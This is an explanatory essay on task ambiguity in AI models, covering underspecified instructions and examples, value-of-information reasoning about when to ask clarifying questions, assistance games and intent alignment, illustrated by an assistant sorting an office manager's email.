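# Task Ambiguity and the Case for AI Models That Ask Before They Act

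## What task ambiguity is and why instructions and examples leave it

Task ambiguity occurs when the instructions and examples a person gives an AI model fit more than one task, but the person wants only one of them. The problem is sharpest for language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write text of their own, because the same model translates, writes code and plans holidays, and has to work out from a few typed lines which job a person wants and how they want it done. Mistakes are more serious with agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a browser or a mailbox, because an agent that picks the wrong task carries it out rather than just giving a bad answer as a chatbot would.

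Models could handle ambiguous requests by getting better at guessing what users want. People often fill the gaps in each other's requests, and a model that has learned from a great deal of human writing might do the same. Alternatively, a model could notice that a request fits several tasks and ask what the user wants before it acts. Questions take up the user's time and guesses can be wrong, so the choice depends on facts about people and models. It also depends on why the ambiguity arises and whether users could remove it by writing better requests, which they mostly could not.

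### The terms

Ruth, who manages an office, gives an assistant access to her mailbox and writes, "Sort my email into the two folders I've made, important messages in one and the rest in the other." The folders are named 1 and 2. Each already contains a few messages, but Ruth doesn't say which folder is for the important ones.

A *task* is the mapping from inputs to outputs that a particular user wants. This definition follows *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which treats a task as a function f from x to y that depends on the user and the context. Recommending articles to two readers with different tastes is therefore two tasks. In Ruth's case, the inputs are messages and the outputs are folders, and a colleague could type the same sentence as Ruth but want the messages sorted differently.

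The *task specification* is everything Ruth supplies to convey the task: her sentence, the messages she has already filed, and any answers she gives later. *Task ambiguity* occurs when that specification fits more than one task. Ruth's fits both "messages from clients are important" and "messages that name a deadline are important", as long as the messages in her folders agree with each.

With *input ambiguity*, the task is clear, but a particular input can be read in more than one way. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a set of test problems for task ambiguity called AmbiBench, illustrates input ambiguity with a nurse who hands a doctor "her phone". The task is to say whose phone it is, but the sentence fits either the nurse or the doctor. In the mailbox example, suppose "important" meant "needs an answer this week", and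 on a Wednesday a client writes "let me know by next Friday". The rule is clear, but "next Friday" could be two days away or nine.

The distinction affects who can help. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, draw a similar line between uncertainty about the task and uncertainty from missing facts, such as the country in "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" They point out that users can usually clarify what they meant but may not know a missing fact either. For example, Ruth knows what she counts as important, but only the client knows which Friday the message refers to.

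*Underspecification* is the omission of requirements that matter, so that several conflicting behaviours all satisfy what the user said. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in roughly this way. Ruth, for example, has not said whether sorted messages should also stay in her inbox. An assistant that moves an unread message out of her inbox has followed her instruction, but she misses the message. Underspecification in an instruction results in task ambiguity, which means that more than one task still fits the instruction.

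Usage varies between papers. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reserves "underspecification" for requests that nobody can complete without the missing information, and uses "semantic ambiguity" for requests that have several complete answers. Whichever term is used, the paper's four categories of missing information are useful: the goal ("Write the summary", but for whom, and how long?), a constraint ("Book a reasonable flight", but up to what price?), an input ("Use the latest dataset", but where is it stored?) and context ("Send the report to the team", but which team?). Ruth's request lacks a constraint because she never says what makes a message important. If she has two email accounts, it also lacks an input.

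### Why examples leave several tasks standing

Suppose Ruth puts messages from clients in one folder and everything else in another. The assistant sees the messages she has filed but doesn't know her rule, so it must also consider the possibility that she sorts by whether a message names a deadline. Assume that half of all messages come from clients, half name a deadline, and clients are no more likely than anyone else to name one.

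The first message cannot rule out either rule, because the assistant does not know which folder is for what. It does fix how the rival would have to read the folders: if the message names a deadline and sits in folder 1, then on the rival rule folder 1 is for deadlines. From there on, every further message has an even chance of contradicting the rival. After n random examples, then:

P(rival survives) = (1/2)^(n−1) = 2^−(n−1)

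The figure is 1/2 after two examples, 1/16 after five, and about one in half a million after twenty. If Ruth had labelled her folders, the first message could have been evidence against the rival, and the figure after n examples would be 2^−n.

Examples rule out a single rival like this quickly, but a message has many other irrelevant features, such as its length, time of day, language, greeting and whether it has an attachment. With a hundred such features, each as independent as the deadline, about six would still fit after five examples. Rules closer to Ruth's own also take longer to rule out. The rule "clients who name a deadline" gives the same answer as hers for three messages in four, so it has about a 24% chance of surviving five examples.

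The features of real messages are also not independent. If two rules agree on a share p of all messages, the wrong one still fits after n examples with probability p^n + (1−p)^n. If clients and deadlines go together 95% of the time, that probability is about 36% after twenty examples. If they always go together, no number of examples can rule out the wrong rule. Tamkin and colleagues likewise say that more examples will identify the intended feature provided the features are "sufficiently decorrelated".

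Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested what models do when two features always occur together in the examples. They showed a model sixteen short texts, eight of them favourable film reviews labelled 1 and eight unfavourable restaurant reviews labelled 0. The label could follow the opinion or the subject. Then they tested the model on texts where the two rules disagree, such as praise for a restaurant. Two versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, mostly went by the opinion. On problems with pairs of sentences, the original version tended to go by shallow features such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions went by the meaning. Stronger models have long since replaced both, but even a stronger model can't tell from the examples alone which rule is meant when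 both fit equally well. In these tests, the model's own leanings decided. A user who wanted the reviews sorted by subject would usually have got a confident wrong answer on the texts where the rules disagree.

Tamkin and colleagues trace the term "task ambiguity" to *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Finn, Xu and Levine, 2018). The paper is about few-shot learning, in which a system practises on many related tasks and then has to learn a new one from a handful of examples. Finn, Xu and Levine argued that even with the best possible prior knowledge, a few examples may not be enough to determine the task. In one of their tests, which used photographs of celebrities, the five positive examples shared three attributes but the intended task involved only two, so three different pairs of attributes explained the examples equally well. The standard method, MAML, returns a single classifier,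 so it finds only one of the three readings, with 89.0% accuracy. Finn, Xu and Levine trained a version that draws many classifiers from the same examples. It found 1.94 of the three readings on average, at 87.8% accuracy.

A second reading is worth losing about a point of accuracy, though on average the system still misses one of the three. More importantly, having several readings gives a system something to ask about. It can check whether they agree, and Finn and colleagues suggest that it could ask a person which one is preferable. They did not test this, but they ran a similar experiment without words, in which the system had to fit a curve and could request a few extra data points. It requested them where its candidate curves disagreed most, and its error fell faster than that of MAML, which requested points at random.

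D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in training itself. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on fresh data from the same source. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how long people stay infectious. Many pairs of β and D give the same rate and so fit the early data equally well, but they predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. Which forecast the model produces depends on the arbitrary starting value used to fit it.

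The same thing happens in large systems. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On ordinary test pictures, all of them scored close to 75.9%, with a spread of about a tenth of a point. On heavily pixelated pictures, the spread was 2.4 points, some twenty times as large, and the ordinary score did not predict which copies would do well. With underspecification, a good predictor may well be among the candidates, but the training procedure provides no way to identify it. In a more familiar kind of failure, the data favor the wrong rule, as when a classifier of skin lesions came to rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious ones. There, one would expect every copy to fail in the same way.

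These experiments have no user to question, and D'Amour and colleagues propose testing models for the behaviour one needs. Still, the lesson applies to the mailbox. If the assistant's rule reproduces every choice Ruth has made so far, that is weak evidence that the assistant has found her rule.

### Why instructions do the same

Ruth could write a somewhat better sentence, but she leaves out much of the missing information for good reason or without realizing it.

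People ordinarily leave some of what they mean unsaid. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) treats this as a property of natural language itself, citing the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers give as much information as the hearer needs and trust the hearer to infer the rest. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) describe people as "often unable or rationally unwilling" to spell out their goals, since it is quicker to let the other party fill in the gaps. People omit details even when they have the full text in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which annotators were asked to convey a complete instruction through a chat window and conveyed all of it 34% of the time.

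Other omissions come from lack of foresight. Yang and colleagues imagine a developer writing instructions for a travel adviser. The developer specifies the subject, a friendly tone, a ban on making bookings and the need to clear up vague preferences, but never thinks of visas or bad weather. Such requirements are easy to miss because they apply only under certain conditions, so someone who tests the adviser on a few domestic trips will see nothing wrong. Other requirements rarely apply but are serious when they do, such as not suggesting dangerous activities. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models met 41.1% of the unstated requirements unprompted, and fewer of the conditional ones. In Ruth's mailbox, the edge cases would be a client's automatic holiday reply, a colleague forwarding a client's complaint, and a fraudster posing as a client. She would have a view on each as soon as she saw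 it, but she doesn't think of them while typing her request.

Sometimes a user has not yet formed the preference an assistant needs to know. Li and colleagues give the mild case of a reader who says she enjoys articles about tennis, and who may want news of the professional circuit or help with her own serve. She could say which at once. She would find it harder to say how much an article's length should count against its topic, because people lack perfect insight into their own preferences. Ruth may never have decided whether former clients count as clients. If she hasn't, no guess about what she wants for them can be right or wrong. Asking her would prompt her to make a decision rather than report one, and the wording of the question may influence what she decides.

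Then there is the cost. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, recall the story by Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers perfect their map until it is as large as the empire. A request that fixed every detail of a picture would approach the size of the picture. Good requests, they argue, state what is essential and leave the rest implicit, and people go wrong by leaving the wrong things unsaid. Li and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula, in which the best way of obtaining a specification s minimises, on average over users,

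α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

where C is the effort that the specification takes, A is the distance between the task f that the user wants and the task f̂ that the model infers, and α and β weigh one against the other. A complete specification brings A down to zero and can still be a bad bargain. If Ruth has two hundred messages, writing rules for every kind of message could take her longer than filing them by hand. Long instructions also have a price on the model's side. Yang and colleagues found that models followed their instructions less reliably as the number of stated requirements grew, with accuracy falling by as much as 19%.

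### The precedent in contracts

Economists and lawyers know this problem from contracts. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the settled view that writing one is routinely impossible. Even a seemingly complete promise, such as to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. The parties cannot think of everything, thinking and drafting cost money, and some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or to verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate.

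Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart for nearly all of these reasons in the design of reward functions, which give an AI system a score for how good an outcome is. They conclude that getting these functions wrong is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The reasons also apply to Ruth's sentence with little change, though Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were not writing about typed requests. Even the planned renegotiation has an equivalent if she intends to review the first twenty messages and correct the assistant.

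Yet contracts usually work because people can infer the terms left unwritten, which is a reason for a model to guess rather than ask. Suppose a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. Its reward doesn't cover vases, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract also omits vases walks around it, because law and custom supply an unwritten term and she knows roughly what it is. Her client wouldn't want her to stop and ask.

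Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that the right answer about the vase can change, for instance if the boxes hold equipment that injured people urgently need or if the vase is sacred. In hard cases the mover and her employer ask lawyers and courts. Implied terms also have a limit that matters more for assistants, because they come from what a community expects of everybody. They rule out deleting Ruth's email, but no law or custom establishes whether clients or deadlines make a message important to her.

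### What a model can do with an ambiguous request

Herlihy and colleagues sort a chatbot's possible replies by taking the question "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?" from a user who names neither the outfit nor the event. The chatbot can refuse, answer directly, hedge, ask a few questions, or interrogate, which for them means more than three. For an assistant that also acts, the options come to these:

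- Guess. The assistant takes the likeliest reading and sorts the mail by it. It can look around first: *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, treats seeking information as an option separate from asking the user, and Ruth's sent mail would show whom she tends to answer quickly.
- Cover several readings. In a chat this is the long reply with a paragraph for each possibility, which the user then has to read. In the mailbox it could mean tagging client messages and deadline messages separately.
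- Ask. "Is it the client or the deadline that makes a message important?"
- Act and accept correction. The assistant sorts twenty messages, shows Ruth the result and changes its rule if she objects. This needs a user who will notice mistakes and actions that she can undo.
- Decline. The assistant leaves the mailbox alone and says why. Nothing goes wrong, and Ruth still has to sort her mail.

Kirchhof and colleagues warn against three extremes: asking so many questions that the user loses interest, giving an answer so long or vague that it covers everything, and making an assumption that the user never learns about. An assistant can also combine acting and asking. If every remaining interpretation of an instruction puts a message in the same folder, the assistant can file it and ask only about the others. When the assistant does guess, stating the guess makes it easier for the user to correct.

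### The argument for letting the model lead

Model-led elicitation is a procedure in which the model, and not the user, chooses what to ask in order to complete the specification. Li and colleagues call the form in which a language model composes its own questions or test cases generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The argument for it has two premises that hold by the meaning of the terms and four that need evidence:

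1. A specification that fits several tasks does not determine what to do with the inputs on which those tasks disagree. (Conceptual.)
2. If two users supply the same specification in the same context and want different tasks, any single guess fails one of them. (Conceptual.)
3. Such cases are common, and the differences matter to the users. (Needs evidence.)
4. Users who could not have closed the gap in advance can answer a question about it. (Needs evidence.)
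5. Models can recognise which gaps matter and find questions that separate the readings. (Needs evidence.)
6. The answer is worth more than the question costs, and guessing, hedging or correcting afterwards would do worse. (Needs evidence, and a judgement about how to weigh time against mistakes.)
7. In those cases, therefore, the model should ask before it acts, and should choose what to ask. (Follows from the rest.)

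The point about two users who write the same words has a short mathematical form. Kirchhof and colleagues split the probability of an output y, given what the user wrote, x, over the possible tasks t:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | t) · P(t | x), summed over all tasks t

(They write an integral, to allow for infinitely many tasks.) Training can perfect the first factor, so that the model does every task flawlessly once it knows which one it is, but the second factor remains. If 60% of the people who would send Ruth's request mean clients and 40% mean deadlines, the best possible guess is clients, which misfiles messages for the other 40% wherever the two rules disagree. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the problem cannot be "trained away", because the information is missing from what the user provided. They are right about cases where it is missing, but a model with access to Ruth's old mail has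 more information in x, and in many everyday cases the split is closer to 99 to 1 than to 60 to 40. Someone who favours guessing can accept the formula and dispute how often the ambiguity matters in practice.

Herlihy and colleagues give an early estimate of how common these gaps are. They sampled 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023, and used a language model to classify them. More than 23% lacked information without which a good answer was difficult. It is clearer that the gaps affect results. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote the instructions for agents that operate a computer to make the criteria for success explicit. More tasks went from unreliable to reliable than the other way. However, the researchers knew what the graders were looking for and wrote the clarifications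 themselves, so the experiment measures how much the missing information helps, not whether an agent would have known to ask for it.

Knowing what to ask is probably the hardest part. M R and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. Both questions fill a gap, but the wood matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. Other requests seem complete even though something is missing. If somebody wants a list of users aged 18 to 34 but forgets to mention the ages, the request reads as an ordinary request for a list of all users. Pu and colleagues reasonably exclude such cases from their tests, because no agent could detect them from the words. Users still make these requests, and an assistant that asks only when something seems to be missing will not ask about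 them.

Whether a question is worth asking depends heavily on the setting. In a chat, a question takes a few seconds. When an agent works through hundreds of steps while its user does something else, Pu and colleagues note that a question interrupts the user and delays the work, and that too many questions erode trust. They also find gaps they call "benign", which agents reliably fill correctly without asking. The choice also depends on how hard a mistake is to fix. If the assistant misfiles a client's message and Ruth notices, she can move it back in a second, so a question beforehand would have wasted her time. If it also sends a polite refusal to the messages it takes to be unimportant, she would much rather have been asked.

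## Assistance games and the value of asking

Ruth's assistant needs a way to weigh the trouble of asking her a question against the mistakes her answer could prevent. The usual theoretical starting point is the assistance game, in which a human and an assistant get the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it and the assistant has to infer that. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the definition that later work builds on.

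### The parts of the game

An assistance game consists of:

- A set of states, S. In the mailbox, a state is where every message currently sits.
- A set of actions for the human, A^H, and another for the assistant, A^R. Ruth can type, file a message or answer a question. The assistant can move messages, wait or ask.
- A transition rule, T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), which gives the probability of each next state.
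- A set Θ of possible reward parameters and a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ). The parameter θ stands for what the human wants, so "clients are important" is one value of θ and "deadlines are important" is another.
- A prior, P₀(s, θ), which both players know.
- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a random draw of s and θ from the prior. Only Ruth sees θ. At each step both players see the state, act, see what the other did and earn the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward.

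The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, though nobody programs either goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot watches a person and infers her reward, assuming she acts optimally. A person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher because she never shows the robot where the spare coffee is. A robot that only watches also can't ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

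In one example of an assistance game, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52 and she is working alone, she does best to make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips will infer that she prefers them and make ninety more, for a total of 92 × 0.52 = 47.84. If she makes one of each, and the robot infers that she values the two about equally, it makes fifty of each and the total is 51. Giving up 0.04 at the start leaves her about 3 ahead. People who know that a machine is learning from them therefore have reason to act differently than they would alone, and an assistant that overlooks this will misread them.

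### From a game to a planning problem

Finding the best policies for two players who know different things is extremely hard in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier, because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. They converted the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for a single planner in which part of the state is hidden. They also showed that the assistant can play optimally if it tracks only the current state and its belief about θ (the probability it gives to each possible θ).

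Later work often goes further and fixes a model of the human, π, which gives the probability of everything she might do for each θ she might have. Ruth then becomes part of the assistant's surroundings, with one hidden property. When she gives the answer y to a question q, the assistant updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π(y | q, θ)

In this planning problem, asking a question is one of the assistant's possible actions. It moves no messages and takes some of Ruth's time, so it is worthwhile only if her answer might change what the assistant does next.

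### When a question is worth its cost

Let U(a, θ) be the worth of an act a when Ruth wants θ. Without asking, the assistant can do no better than the act with the highest expected worth under its present belief. If it asks first, it can choose a different act for each answer. The value of information (VOI) is the difference between the two:

VOI = Σ P(y) · max_a E[U(a, θ) | y] − max_a E[U(a, θ)], summed over all answers y

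VOI is never negative, because the assistant can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway, in which case VOI is zero. The assistant should ask when VOI outweighs the drawbacks of asking, such as the time Ruth spends reading the question and replying. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language models and traces the idea to decision theorists of the 1960s.

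Suppose the assistant gives "clients" a probability of 0.7 and "deadlines" 0.3. Acting on the right reading is worth 10, a question costs 1, and Ruth's answer settles the matter. The best choice then depends on what happens after a wrong guess:

| Case | Act at once | Ask first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong act is worth −2 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−2) = 6.4 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Ask |
| Ruth can put a wrong act right for 2 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 9.4 | 9 | Act |
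| A wrong act is final and worth −100 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23 | 9 | Ask |
| Both readings recommend the same act | 10 | 9 | Act |

In the first case, VOI is 10 − 6.4 = 3.6, well above the penalty of 1 for asking. With two readings and a reliable answer, VOI is the probability of guessing wrong times the difference in value between a right act and a wrong one. Here that difference is 12, so the assistant should ask unless it is more than about 92% sure of its guess (1 − 1/12).

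Even when mistakes are easy to correct, acting is better than asking only if Ruth notices enough of them. If she catches a share d of the wrong acts and the rest stay at −2, acting is worth 6.4 + 3d. That beats asking only if she catches more than 87% of them, which is a lot to expect when the assistant has filed two hundred messages while she was in a meeting.

When a wrong act can't be undone and is worth −100, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99% sure. But comparing with −23 overstates the value of the answer, because an assistant that can't ask could also leave the mailbox alone, which is worth 0. Compared with doing nothing, the answer is worth 10 rather than 33.

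In the last case, a client writes about a deadline, and both rules put the message in the important folder. The assistant would still learn from Ruth's answer which rule she uses, and the information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty, would be 0.88 bits, as in the other three cases. But her answer has no value for this decision, because the message goes to the same folder either way.

The answer to a question may also be useful for later messages. Suppose the two rules disagree on 100 of Ruth's 200 messages, and each misfiled message lowers her utility by only 0.1. Asking isn't worthwhile for any single message, where the expected loss from not asking is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, but it is for the whole batch, where the expected loss is 0.3 × 100 × 0.1 = 3. An assistant that considers each message separately would never ask, and would have a 30% chance of misfiling half the mailbox.

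An assistant that looks only one question ahead can also go wrong. Suppose Ruth writes "Send the client the contract" when there are two clients and two versions of the contract, with all four combinations equally likely. Sending the right combination is worth 10, sending any other is worth −10, and sending nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks only which client she means, it still has an even chance of sending the wrong version, so sending is worth 0 on average, the same as sending nothing. The same is true if it asks only about the version, so neither question has any value by itself. But the two answers together are worth 10, minus 2 for asking. An assistant gets this right if it plans two questions ahead or asks about both in one message.

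### Learning while acting

Many systems first fit a reward function to a person's feedback and then pursue it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues argue for a single policy that switches between learning the reward and acting as needed. They imagine a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is busy and can't yet say whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. If the robot had to learn the full reward before acting, it would wait. A robot planning in an assistance game instead makes the dough, which every pie needs, and asks about the filling when she is free.

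Such a robot can also put off a question until the answer matters. In another example, the robot doesn't know whether wormy apples go in the bin or on the compost, and it asks only if it finds a worm. A system that learns the whole reward in advance can't know which questions will come up, so it would have to ask about worms every time or never.

Shah and colleagues also show that the advantage disappears if the person can only answer questions and all the questions come before any of the work. Assistance is then equivalent to learning the reward first. The benefit therefore comes from the timing of the questions and from what people reveal by acting, and it is larger in longer tasks.

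Shah points out in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* that a robot can learn about people's preferences without any effort from them, because they have usually already arranged the places where they live and work to suit themselves. By itself, this evidence would bias the robot toward leaving everything as it is. An assistant that studied Ruth's inbox could conclude that she likes her mail unsorted. Shah therefore has the robot treat the reward as still unknown, form an initial belief about it from the arrangement, and update that belief as it interacts with the user.

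### Large games

POMDPs are difficult to solve, and for years researchers worked only on toy assistance games with fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) took on a much larger game, with over 10^400 possible goals. It is based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. A person and an assistant can both place and break blocks in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 cubes, but only the person sees the plan of the house. A correct move earns a point and an incorrect one loses a point.

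The researchers first tried PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and reward, and got assistants that built almost nothing. An assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly places blocks wrongly at first, so it learns from its early rewards mainly to leave blocks alone. In their own method, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the rewards and what the person will do next, and a separate search procedure uses those predictions to try out sequences of moves before choosing one. The design extends AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind system that mastered chess and Go.

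In tests, a simulated human working alone completed 70.8% of the house with 200 building actions. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 79.8% and the human needed 158 actions. The assistant built about 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant. They found it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained mainly by imitation, and nearly as helpful as an expert human.

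This assistant can't ask questions in words because it can only move, place blocks and break them. It learns from corrections instead. In one session it built the walls too high, the player broke a single block, and the assistant removed the other extra blocks. The results are therefore good evidence for guessing and accepting correction when the player can see a wrong block and remove it with one action, but much weaker evidence for doing the same with an assistant that sends email.

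In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked how well two players can do if they start without a common language and have to learn to understand each other over many rounds. In each round the human sees what she wants, which may have changed since the last round, and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds. Even a small game, with ten possible wants and five actions for each player, has 5^15, or about thirty billion, pairs of policies.

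The paper gives the first learning methods for such games that provably run in a reasonable time. Over many rounds, they earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, which most computer scientists believe is false.

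The 63% is a worst-case guarantee, and typical games may go much better. But it holds only if the human also follows an algorithm, which Ruth won't do. The games are hard because her few actions must both earn reward and signal what she wants. If she can state her wish with almost no effort, most of that difficulty goes away, which favours asking her in plain language. Asking doesn't help with wishes she can't put into words.

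### When the assistant misreads the user

The proof that information never hurts assumes that the assistant interprets answers correctly. Suppose Ruth replies in a hurry and is right only 60% of the time, but the assistant assumes she is always right. In the first case in the table, acting on her answer is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = 5.2. That is less than the 6.4 from never asking, even before counting the time she spent on the question. An assistant that knew how reliable her answers were would ask only if they were right more than about 78% of the time.

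Overconfidence has the opposite effect. If the assistant is 95% sure of its reading when the evidence supports only 70%, it puts the value of asking at 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, skips the question, and earns 6.4 on average instead of the 9 it would have earned by asking.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) examines users who are still learning what they like. In each round, a simulated person suggests one of several options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, and the assistant makes the actual choice. Over 100,000 runs, the assistant improved results for most kinds of learner when it accounted for the fact that they were learning. When it assumed that the person already knew the best option and only made occasional mistakes, the results could be worse than with no assistance.

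This is also a problem for the basic game, which assumes that the human knows θ from the start. If Ruth has never decided whether former clients count as clients, her first few filings may be experiments. An assistant that treats them as settled policy will become confident too early and stop asking while she is still making up her mind.

An assistant can also go wrong by assuming that the user acts as she would alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that this can leave her unable to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot has to work out which of two shapes she wants. At one point, the shape she wants calls for a block at the side. The other shape, an L, needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. She places a block at the side. If she were working alone, she would make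 that move for certain if she wanted her shape, and half the time if she wanted the L. So if the robot's belief in her shape was b before the move, afterwards it is:

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

When b is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2, so the robot still assigns the L a higher probability and completes it. A block on top would have been worse, since it fits only the L, so no placement of her next block will stop the robot from building the wrong thing.

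The robot can resolve this by assuming that she knows it is watching and chooses her moves to be understood. Then a block at the side means her shape, a block on top means the L, and one move is enough. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an exact solution to every assistance game in which the players can match each goal with its own distinguishing action. Other researchers have worried that such robots are more sensitive to mistakes about how their users behave. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that even with a wrong model, the robot responds more readily to what the user does, so she has more control over the outcome. Their block builder can't speak, but a user who can type "no, the other one" can correct a misunderstanding more easily, provided that the assistant doesn't treat her words as one more piece of weak evidence.

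### More than one user

Suppose Ruth shares the mailbox with a colleague, and the assistant uses whichever rule gives the two of them the larger total benefit. Sorting by client is worth 2 more to Ruth than sorting by deadline, while sorting by deadline is worth 3 more to her colleague. If both answer honestly, the assistant sorts by deadline. If Ruth instead says her preference is worth 4, the assistant sorts by client.

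A single user has no reason to mislead an assistant that shares their reward, but one of several users may. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) show that design can't fully remove this incentive. They consider a robot that learns from several people's demonstrations and then acts for all of them. Ideally, each person would have a best way to demonstrate that didn't depend on what the others did. They use a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that when the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards, a procedure that doesn't involve chance has this property only if it allows just two possible outcomes or lets one person decide.

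Their partial solution is to make people sacrifice something when they mislead the robot. If people take turns operating it and live with the results, a person who feigns a preference ends up with something she likes less. Typing a false answer requires no such sacrifice. So although asking every user what they want is quick, it may also be the easiest method to exploit.

### Would a trained network reason this way?

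Rohin Shah considers assistance games a good framework but doubts they suit how developers now build capable AI. The programmer of an assistance game specifies the possible rewards and how likely each one is, whereas training a large neural network only rewards good behaviour on the training examples, and many different networks would behave well on those. Some might consider several readings of a request and narrow them down, while others might have learned habits that look the same in training. D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of difference among their fifty image classifiers.

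Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this discourages clarifying questions, because the goal is a reply that rates well on its own.

Training on an assistance game can teach an assistant to seek the information it needs. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two networks together to collect objects on a small grid. Only one of them, the principal, knew which of two kinds of object to collect, but both earned the same reward. When the principal was penalised for moving, the pair scored 3.6 on average, compared with 1.2 for the principal alone and 4.0 for a pair in which the assistant also knew the target. The assistant learned to seek information without being programmed to, and in a task that called for questions, it learned to ask them through its movements on the grid.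 People who took over the principal's role also scored significantly higher with the assistant than alone.

That settles only part of Shah's doubt. The assistant did what the theory recommends on tasks much like the ones it had practised, but its scores don't show whether it had learned something like a belief about its partner's goal or a set of moves that happened to work on those grids. The difference would matter on an unfamiliar task. Developers can partly avoid the problem by doing the calculation outside the network. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose possible readings of a request and score each act against them, while a fixed rule determines whether to ask. Developers can inspect the rule, but the probabilities still come from the model, and if they are overconfident the system will skip questions that Ruth would have wanted to answer.

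## Intent alignment: is a wrong guess a failure of motive or of competence?

If an assistant sorts Ruth's mail by client when she meant by deadline, it has let her down, but it may still have been trying to do what she wanted. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed a definition of alignment that makes this distinction. An AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This became known as *intent alignment*, and Christiano defined it the same way in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast.

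The definition covers the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An aligned assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, miss a bad side effect or be wrong about its operator's tastes. Knowing Ruth better would improve its help without making it more aligned in Christiano's sense.

### Apples and oranges

Suppose an assistant goes to the shop to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is trying to do what H wants in the *de dicto* sense, because it is trying to do whatever H wants and is mistaken about what that is. It is not doing so in the *de re* sense, because it isn't trying to get oranges, the particular thing H wants. Christiano chose the *de dicto* sense, so he counts the assistant as aligned. He thought the *de re* sense was also defensible, but it would have brought in many problems that he expected to need different techniques.

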